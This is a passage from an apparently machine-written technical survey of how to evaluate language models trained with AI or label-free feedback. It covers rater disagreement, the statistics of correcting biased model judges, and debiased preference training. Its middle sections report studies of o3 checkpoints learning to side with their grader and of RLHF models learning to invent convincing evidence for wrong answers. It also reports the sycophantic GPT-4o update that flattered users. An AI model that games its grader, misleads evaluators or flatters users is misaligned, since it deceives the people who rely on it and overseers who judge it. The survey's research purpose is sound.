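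One of those rewards, token-level entropy, led early on. The model trained with it solved 16.6% of problems at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for the model trained with the test-based reward. But results for all four then levelled off or declined, with self-certainty falling to 9.3% by step 200, so the method with the best early result would have been a poor choice.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) reported much the same pattern in maths a year earlier. Pretrained models improved for about 20 steps, mostly by following instructions better, and then declined, in some cases below their starting level. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and improved throughout. That fits the theory if the model's confident answers were usually correct, though longer training might still have ended in collapse.

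The comparison with preferences is limited because these rewards come from the current policy, so any growth in its confidence feeds back into the reward. ICM fixes its labels before training starts, and a reward model trained on them stays the same while the policy changes. This prevents the feedback loop, but the policy can still exploit the reward model's errors. Methods in which a model repeatedly grades its own responses are closer to the maths experiments, because the grader changes along with the policy. The collapse in maths was visible because the answers could be checked against a key. Advice and essays have no such key, so a developer who watched only the reward would see it rise and could miss a similar collapse.

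### Learning to side with the grader

A policy can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than exploiting one particular error. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

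The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader to see whether its behavior changed too. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders valued finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model cares about the grader's opinion, the two copies should behave differently.

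Højmark and colleagues applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also sided with the grader more on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. The documents in these evaluations described preferences about matters such as quotation mark style. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to any document they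 learned from.

The o3 run was training for capabilities, and the study did not test AI feedback or other label-free preference signals. But training on those signals also rewards a policy for satisfying a grader, so the same tendency could develop. This tendency would weaken every check the policy can recognise, including held-out human comparisons. A reward-seeking policy has an incentive to write what people like when it expects them to grade its responses, but may behave differently when it expects no grader or a careless one. Raters could therefore also judge responses from ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of grading.

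## Whether people's comparisons are a sound standard

Developers trust a model judge because it agrees with people, and they check whether a policy has learned the wrong idea of "better" by asking people to judge selected pairs of responses. Both practices treat human comparisons as the standard. Critics object that people misjudge responses, especially when they are short of time or can't check the facts. They also object that a preference is not the same as a value, so even a careful comparison may measure the wrong thing.

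### How raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find their causes, and some had more than one. Different tastes in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, one answer on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace was 356 words long and the other was 53. Prompts with more than one reasonable reading contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of what the majority likes, but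 it wouldn't make one taste correct. Model judges don't solve this problem either, since Zhang and colleagues found that they consistently pick a winner on pairs that raters disagree on, which can penalise a policy for asking what an ambiguous prompt means.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, a rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to a reworded version.

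These inconsistencies don't simply average out. The less consistent raters in the second dataset gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and excluding them reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. However, both datasets consist of scores for single items, and raters have little to judge in a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between two responses when one is clearly better.

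Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a fluent justification is poor evidence that a rater chose carefully. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of responses and justify each choice. On 200 occasions, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. Their original choices were not necessarily arbitrary, since they could no longer see the two responses side by side and some of their justifications fitted the response they had actually picked.

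### Length, style and accuracy

Raters could also be consistent and still reward the wrong features. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used about 115,000 comparisons to estimate what drives votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). A language model scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. The table gives the estimated win rates for a user with average tastes when two responses differ in only one respect. The last figure follows from the study's coefficient for hedging.

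| Advantage or difference | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Hedges tentatively | About 47.5% |

Users therefore penalize serious errors, but a longer answer with small errors can beat a shorter one with none. Sounding confident helps only a little on average. The study estimates that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure is uncertain because it assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, and because mistakes by the model that scored accuracy could make users look more indifferent to it than they are.

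A French government website, Compar:IA, collects similar votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found that responses with more bold text won more often, even after accounting for length, wording and the model that wrote the response. A one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, which would turn an even contest into a win rate of about 53%. Adjusting for all the features they measured moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. Some of what looks like bias may be real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

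### More convincing without being more correct

Errors of this size matter more if training teaches a policy to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. In separate runs, they trained the question-answering model with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and with a task-specific one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. To imitate a hurried human check, they rewarded the programming model using only the two simplest tests for each problem.

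People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators who judged answers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten who judged programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. In the table, a false approval is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
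|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs.

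A partial replication casts doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the original code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models weren't given the passages. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When the researchers restored the passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the passages cut again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

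They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers defend the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often can't check everything. The human results are still evidence that evaluators can judge a policy less accurately after it is trained than before, but they are much weaker evidence that training on well-informed feedback causes this. For label-free methods, the risk is probably greatest when neither the model that supplies the feedback nor the human raters can check the facts.

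*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test about marketplace products, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and misleading uses of true statements also became more common. But a satisfaction rating doesn't show whether the evaluator believed the misleading claims.

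### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial release provides evidence from real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before launching a model update. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version, suggested that users liked it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no pre-launch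 evaluation tracked it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user tests were not fully independent of training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of rating, so a policy that had learned to win approval with flattery would tend to do well on both. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It did not publish the test results, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or whether some groups disliked it.

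OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and improve its tests of whether models follow its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave.

### Why a preference may not express a value

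The second objection is that people's choices can conflict with their values. A user might enjoy flattery and choose it in a fair comparison, but still think that an assistant shouldn't flatter people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and as the target of alignment.

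Their argument starts from the difference between thin and thick concepts. "Preferred" is thin because it ranks one option above another without saying why. Honesty, humour and health are thick because they describe something as well as evaluating it. People construct their preferences from reasons that involve thick concepts. Suppose two raters choose the same response, one because it is accurate and the other because it is kind. Their labels are identical, but they might disagree about a response that is accurate but harsh. A record of choices without reasons is therefore an unreliable guide to new cases.

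A single score also assumes that people can always trade one value off against another. If someone picks a frank response and a gentle one equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the two are equal in value, so any small improvement to the gentle one should make the person pick it more often. But someone torn between frankness and gentleness may stay just as torn after a spelling mistake in the gentle response is fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such values incommensurable. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

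They propose aligning each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. They also object to adding up different people's preferences, partly because this confuses a judgment about a particular norm with an overall preference. They describe their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not as decisive proof of any one claim.

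### What comparisons can still measure

A supporter of preference tests can accept much of this criticism. Held-out comparisons are useful as long as people's choices are evidence about whether a model serves them well, even if values don't consist of preferences. Developers also keep these choices out of training, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit differences between preferences and values.

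The alternatives also need human judgment, because someone has to decide what a good assistant would do and whether a response meets that standard. A developer can respond to the criticism by asking raters about that standard directly, such as which response is more honest instead of which they prefer.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that an ordinary comparison is most trustworthy when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already have stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. Even a preference that people form on the spot can be informative. For example, a rater who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. This supports using comparisons to find out whether people prefer one model's summaries to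 another's, but it gives much less support to the claim that a model with a high win rate on everyday prompts shares people's values.

### Collective Constitutional AI

An experiment with publicly chosen principles shows that an overall comparison can reveal little about values. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults, selected to be broadly representative, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

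The voting platform sorted participants into two opinion groups. To avoid rules that only the larger group liked, the researchers ranked each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the groups:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just under the cut-off of about 0.723. One with 99% and 40% support scores 0.40. The selected statements became the Public constitution. Huang and colleagues trained one model on it and another on the Standard constitution, which Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The rest of the training was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the Public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

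Raters then talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
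| Match with US political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher for every group |

The helpfulness scores are practically equal. The 22-point difference on harm corresponds to a win rate of only about 53%, and Huang and colleagues call it "only just statistically significant". Its direction is unclear, because the paper labels the score harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another.

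The two models differed more clearly on other tests. The Public model relied less on stereotypes, especially about disability. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. But on political questions, the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, which probably explains why it matched every political group's views less closely. It was less representative by that measure, but the public's principle of impartiality may have required it not to take sides.

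Near-equal Elo scores therefore don't mean the two constitutions are interchangeable. The raters judged helpfulness and harm, not impartiality or accessibility, and many of their conversations may never have touched on the points where the constitutions differ. Even where they did, opposite preferences among raters can cancel out in an average. But the other tests don't show that the Public model followed the public's wishes better, since the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. Comparisons test the values raters are asked about, on the prompts they see. Constitutional AI's changed instructions also showed that the question put to raters can affect which model wins.

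### Improving human tests

Expert raters may notice problems that ordinary users miss. OpenAI's testers are the clearest example, although they sensed a problem without identifying it. But experts can disagree with each other, as they did in *GDPval*. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' comparisons of medical answers, still checks whether length, headings, lists, bold text and citations influence their choices. In Wen and colleagues' study, the trained model misled the programming evaluators although they had relevant experience.

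Raters also need time and tools for checking facts. The correct answers in the passage-reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people can set a reliable standard under better conditions. Raters have to use the tools thoroughly, too. In a pilot study, the programming evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had about 34 tests per problem, written without time pressure. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study doesn't show how many errors a longer one would prevent.

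Delayed judgments could help where people learn later whether advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a plausible response to flattery, but the company reported no results from it. Delay also won't help users who never discover that an answer was wrong.

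The evidence is better for sampling raters by group and reporting where the groups disagree. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset with low overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.25), in which raters within many demographic groups agreed closely with each other but differed significantly from the majority. These raters were labelling tweets, not comparing models, but the same pattern could easily mislead a developer. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers model A by 60% to 40%, and the rest prefer model B by 80% to 20%. Model A's overall win rate is 52%, which looks like a tie even though the smaller group clearly prefers model B.

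Reports should also separate disagreement that comes from mistakes from disagreement that comes from the task itself. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first noise and the second signal. Showing raters a few pairs twice helps to tell them apart. A rater who reverses a choice is probably unsure or inattentive, while two groups that disagree with each other but repeat their own choices probably have different views. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items as an inexpensive check, but leave open how many are needed.

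Finally, developers can test responses against each written principle separately. The results in Collective Constitutional AI show that a specific test can find a difference in bias that overall comparisons miss, although the bias benchmark was not designed around either constitution. Such tests cover only the faults that someone has written down, and the medical rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study rewarded responses that grew longer and less accurate. A principle is also of little use without a test for it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

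## How many human comparisons are needed and how far a judge can replace them

Even careful raters see only a sample of the prompts a model will meet in use, so every win rate contains some chance error. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a win rate $p$ from $n$ of them is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, each way, so a measured win rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 56%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons.

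A developer planning a test should also consider its power, the chance that it detects a real difference. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of comparisons is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 65% | 87 |

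Many recent human tests of rubric-trained policies used 100 to 200 pairs. Tests of that size can reliably detect a true win rate of 60% to 64% but usually miss a smaller lead.

### No significant difference and no difference

A win rate is not significant when its confidence interval includes 50%, as with the 52% for AI feedback against human feedback on helpful dialogue. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the two models are equally good. In a test with 20 comparisons, even 14 wins and 6 losses would not be significant.

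To show that two policies are equivalent, developers first decide how large a difference they could accept, for example a true win rate between 45% and 55%. The standard test then requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside that range. If the policies really are equal, about 860 comparisons give an 80% chance of passing. Narrowing the range to 48–52% raises the number of comparisons needed to about 5,400.

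These numbers assume that each comparison provides fresh information. If five people judge the same pair of responses, their verdicts will tend to agree because they are all reacting to the same text. With $m$ judgments per pair and a correlation of $r$ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)r$$

Suppose 500 judgments cover only 100 pairs, with five raters per pair and a correlation of 0.3 between ratings of the same pair. The factor is then 2.2, so the 500 judgments are equivalent to about 227 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±4.4 points to ±6.5.

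Using only a few raters can lose more information. If five people judge 100 different pairs each, a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same person makes the 500 judgments only as informative as 84 independent ones. For a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to use many prompts and many raters, and to repeat only a few pairs to measure agreement. Evaluators can account for the remaining repetition by resampling whole prompts or whole raters, rather than single verdicts, when they calculate the confidence interval.

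### How a judge's errors change the win rate

With thousands of verdicts from a model judge, the sampling error becomes very small. But the judge's errors can shift the win rate by an amount that more verdicts won't reduce.

Suppose a judge sides with the new model 85% of the time when people prefer that model, and 30% of the time when they prefer its opponent. If people's true win rate for the new model is $\theta$, the judge's win rate $w$ will be

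$$w = 0.85\,\theta + 0.30\,(1-\theta)$$

| People's win rate | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 52.0% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 74.0% |

When people prefer the new model and its opponent equally often, the judge shows a clear win for the new model. The new model also appears to win when people reject it 60% of the time. When people prefer it more than about 67% of the time, the judge understates its lead. With 10,000 verdicts on an even match, the judge's 95% interval would be about 56.5% to 58.5%, which excludes the true value of 50%.

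People can measure the judge's error rates by judging a sample of the same pairs. Call the two rates $h$ (0.85 here) and $f$ (0.30). Solving the equation above for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{w - f}{h - f}$$

For the even match, this is (0.575 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30), or 50%. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to correct disease rates for errors in diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to win rates for six older models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six.

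### When the correction fails

The correction divides by $h - f$, known as Youden's J, which measures how much the judge's verdict depends on what people prefer. If a judge picks the new model 55% of the time when people do and 45% of the time when they don't, J is 0.10. An error of one percentage point in the judge's win rate then becomes an error of ten points in the corrected win rate.

Even a fairly good judge can make the estimate less precise than using people alone. In the running example, suppose a developer has 500 human comparisons and unlimited judge verdicts. If the developer uses the human comparisons only to estimate $h$ and $f$, then by Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula the corrected win rate has 2.2 times the variance of a win rate calculated directly from those 500 comparisons. The interval is ±6.5 points instead of ±4.4.

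When the match is even and the judge is equally accurate in both directions, the correction beats human comparisons alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task.

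A judge's error rates may also differ between the models it evaluates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring these rates on one model and reusing them for another. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, one judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other's was 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, using shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. The judges were marking correctness, but Fiedler notes that the same equation applies to win rates.

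Training can cause the same problem, since it changes the responses the judge evaluates. Suppose the policy learns a habit that raises $f$ from 0.30 to 0.40, while people still prefer its responses exactly half the time. The judge's win rate rises to 62.5%. Correcting it with the old rates gives 59%, so the developer would report a substantial win even though the true win rate is still 50%.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for every model, with a confidence interval, before relying on shared error rates. These measurements take some of the labelling effort that sharing was meant to save. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the judge's error rates in the estimation, and can use different rates for different kinds of output.

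### Combining a human sample with many judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the human comparisons. It starts from the judge's win rate on a large set of pairs, then adds the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's on a small set that both have judged:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

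Here $J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new model and 0 otherwise, $H$ is the same for the human preference, $N$ is the number of pairs that only the judge sees, and $n$ is the number that people also see. In the even match, the judge's average is 57.5% and the average difference is −7.5 points, so the estimate is centred on 50%. The estimate is centred on the human win rate however biased the judge is, as long as both sets are random samples of the same kind of pair.

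The two sets are separate, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(H-J)}{n}$$

With unlimited judge verdicts, the first term disappears. In the example, on 7.5% of pairs people prefer the new model and the judge doesn't, and on 15% the reverse happens. The variance of the difference between human and judge verdicts is 0.225 − 0.075², or 0.219, while the variance of a human verdict alone is 0.25. The ratio of 0.88 means PPI reduces the number of human comparisons needed by about 12%, so the developer needs 439 to match the precision of 500 without PPI.

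This simple version trusts the judge too much. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{large}} - \bar J_{\text{small}}\right)$$

$\bar H$ is the new model's win rate with people on the small set, and the other two terms are its win rates with the judge on the large and small sets. If its win rate with the judge is higher on the small set than on the large one, the prompts in the small set probably suit the new model better, and the estimate should come down a little. Suppose people prefer the new model in 52% of the small set, and the judge prefers it in 60% of the small set and 57.5% of the large one. With $\lambda = 1$, which is ordinary PPI, the estimate is 49.5%. The best $\lambda$ here is 0.56, which gives 50.6%.

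With unlimited judge verdicts, the best weight is the covariance of $H$ and $J$ divided by the variance of $J$. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\text{Var}(H)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's verdicts and the judge's. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.31, so the developer saves 31% of the human comparisons and needs 345 instead of 500. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that even simple PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The older method uses the human sample only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores how often the people in it preferred the new model.

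An advantage of the older correction, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show, is that it remains valid when the human-judged win rate differs between the human sample and the main test, provided $h$ and $f$ stay the same. PPI can be biased in this case. If the human sample came from an earlier policy that people preferred only 25% of the time, simple PPI would estimate the win rate in the even match at 39% instead of 50%.

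The number of human comparisons saved depends heavily on the judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences in LMArena-style data. The table assumes an even match, unlimited judge verdicts and errors equally common in both directions.

| Judge's agreement with people | Human comparisons to match 500, simple PPI | With the best weight |
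|---|---|---|
| 68% | 633 | 433 |
| 80% | 400 | 320 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 |

With a judge like GPT-5.2, simple PPI is worse than ignoring the judge, and the best weight saves only 13%.

A judge can often agree with people without reducing the number of human comparisons needed. Suppose people prefer the new model on 90% of pairs, and the judge picks it on a random 90% of pairs without reading the responses. They will agree 82% of the time, and the judge's win rate will be exactly right. But the developer can't know that without asking people, and will need just as many human comparisons as without the judge, because the judge's verdicts carry no information about people's.

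### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method using the same kind of random samples can do better than PPI with the best weight. They also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, PPI can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see why, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge marks its answers with 90% accuracy. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers, its ten mistakes must be rejections of correct ones, so only half of its 20 rejections are right. If it catches fewer wrong answers, still only half of its rejections are right. In the best case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. If the judge's accuracy continues to match the model's as both approach 100%, the best possible saving approaches 50%. Such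 a judge is right no more often than a rule that approves every answer, so its verdicts reveal little about which answers are wrong.

The theorem applies when the judge's rate of agreement with the correct verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, which for a win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. The running example falls outside the theorem because the model wins 50% of comparisons and the judge agrees with people 77.5% of the time. Its 31% saving comes from the correlation alone. If people preferred the new model 85% of the time and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time, the factor-of-two limit would apply.

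Real savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's yes-or-no verdicts reduced the labels needed by less than half on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead saved more labels, but still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

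The limit is a particular problem for self-judging. If a model grades its answers by checking whether it would give the same answer again, it will approve nearly all of them, including the wrong ones. Because its verdicts will hardly vary, they will save almost no labels. A model that reconsiders its answers may catch some mistakes, but the limit still applies unless its verdicts are right more often than its answers. Dorner and colleagues point out that this can happen when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could, at best, reduce the labels needed by a factor of four.

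Preferences may be such a task, since choosing between two essays is often easier than writing a good one. A self-judge that overrates its own responses isn't ruled out either, because the human sample can be used to measure and remove the bias. But the self-judge must be able to tell which of its responses people will like less, and a policy trained on its own verdicts has already learned to avoid the faults it can detect.

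*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no human sample and instead estimates the errors of several imperfect raters from their patterns of agreement. It assumes the raters' errors are independent after accounting for features of the task, such as difficulty. Panels of model judges often share errors, so the assumption is risky when checking a label-free policy. For developers who do collect human votes, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

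### Correcting biased feedback during training

The same idea can correct the training signal as well as the evaluation. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapted direct preference optimization. Their version, DB-DPO, calculates the loss (the quantity that training minimises) on many AI-labelled pairs, then subtracts an estimate of the error that the AI labels introduce:

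$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell_j(\text{AI label}) - \ell_j(\text{human label})\right]$$

The sum covers pairs that have both kinds of label, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$. The weights $w_j$ adjust for human-labelled responses that may come from a different model.

Xia and colleagues deliberately biased each AI labeller towards the first response, longer responses or its own style. The labellers then agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. In the main experiments, 20% of the training data had target labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against responses from the dataset for the other tasks.

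| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | DB-DPO | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO recovered between 29% and 55% of what the developer loses by using biased labels, but no people made these new judgments. For summaries and dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 provided labels in place of human annotators and also judged the results in the table. A sentiment model did both for film reviews. DB-DPO also beat the uncorrected method by about two points on summaries and dialogue when the judge was GPT-6 Luna, which had no role in training. A second method from the same paper was less reliable. On summaries with 30% target labels, its win rate with GPT-6 Luna as judge was 63.5%, against 68.8% for its uncorrected counterpart.

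Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that removing all the bias is a mistake when human labels are scarce. However many AI labels a developer adds, the noise in an unbiased correction can't fall below a level set by the number of human labels. ABC-Align therefore applies only part of the correction. With plentiful AI labels, the best share is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the AI labels' bias, $n$ is the number of human labels in each training batch, and $S$ measures the noise in those labels that the AI labels can't cancel. If the squared bias equals the remaining noise, the method applies half the correction. As the bias or the number of human labels grows, the share approaches 1.

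In one test, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with human labels on 1% of the data and AI labels on the rest. A fifth of the AI labels were wrong. The model matched held-out preferences 77% of the time, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for human labels alone. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization, ABC-Align scored 72% with human labels on 5% of the data, while human labels alone scored 68% even when they covered 30%.

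The AI labels in these two tests were copies of the datasets' own labels, with 20% flipped at random in the first test and 10% in the second. Random errors are the least harmful kind. In a harder test with real reward models as labellers, ABC-Align still did best. But even with a labeller that agreed with people no more often than chance, ABC-Align scored 71%, against 66% for human labels alone. Those AI labels should have carried little information about human preferences, so some of the improvement may come from something other than better use of AI labels. The researchers measured preference accuracy on fixed pairs and did not ask people to compare the trained policies' responses.

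Both methods are no longer label-free, since human preference labels now shape the policy. The smallest share that Xia and colleagues tested on summaries was 5% of 14,764 prompts, or about 740 labels. That is nearly enough to detect a true win rate of 55% in a held-out test, but the developer can't use the same labels both to shape the policy and to test it.

### A costed plan

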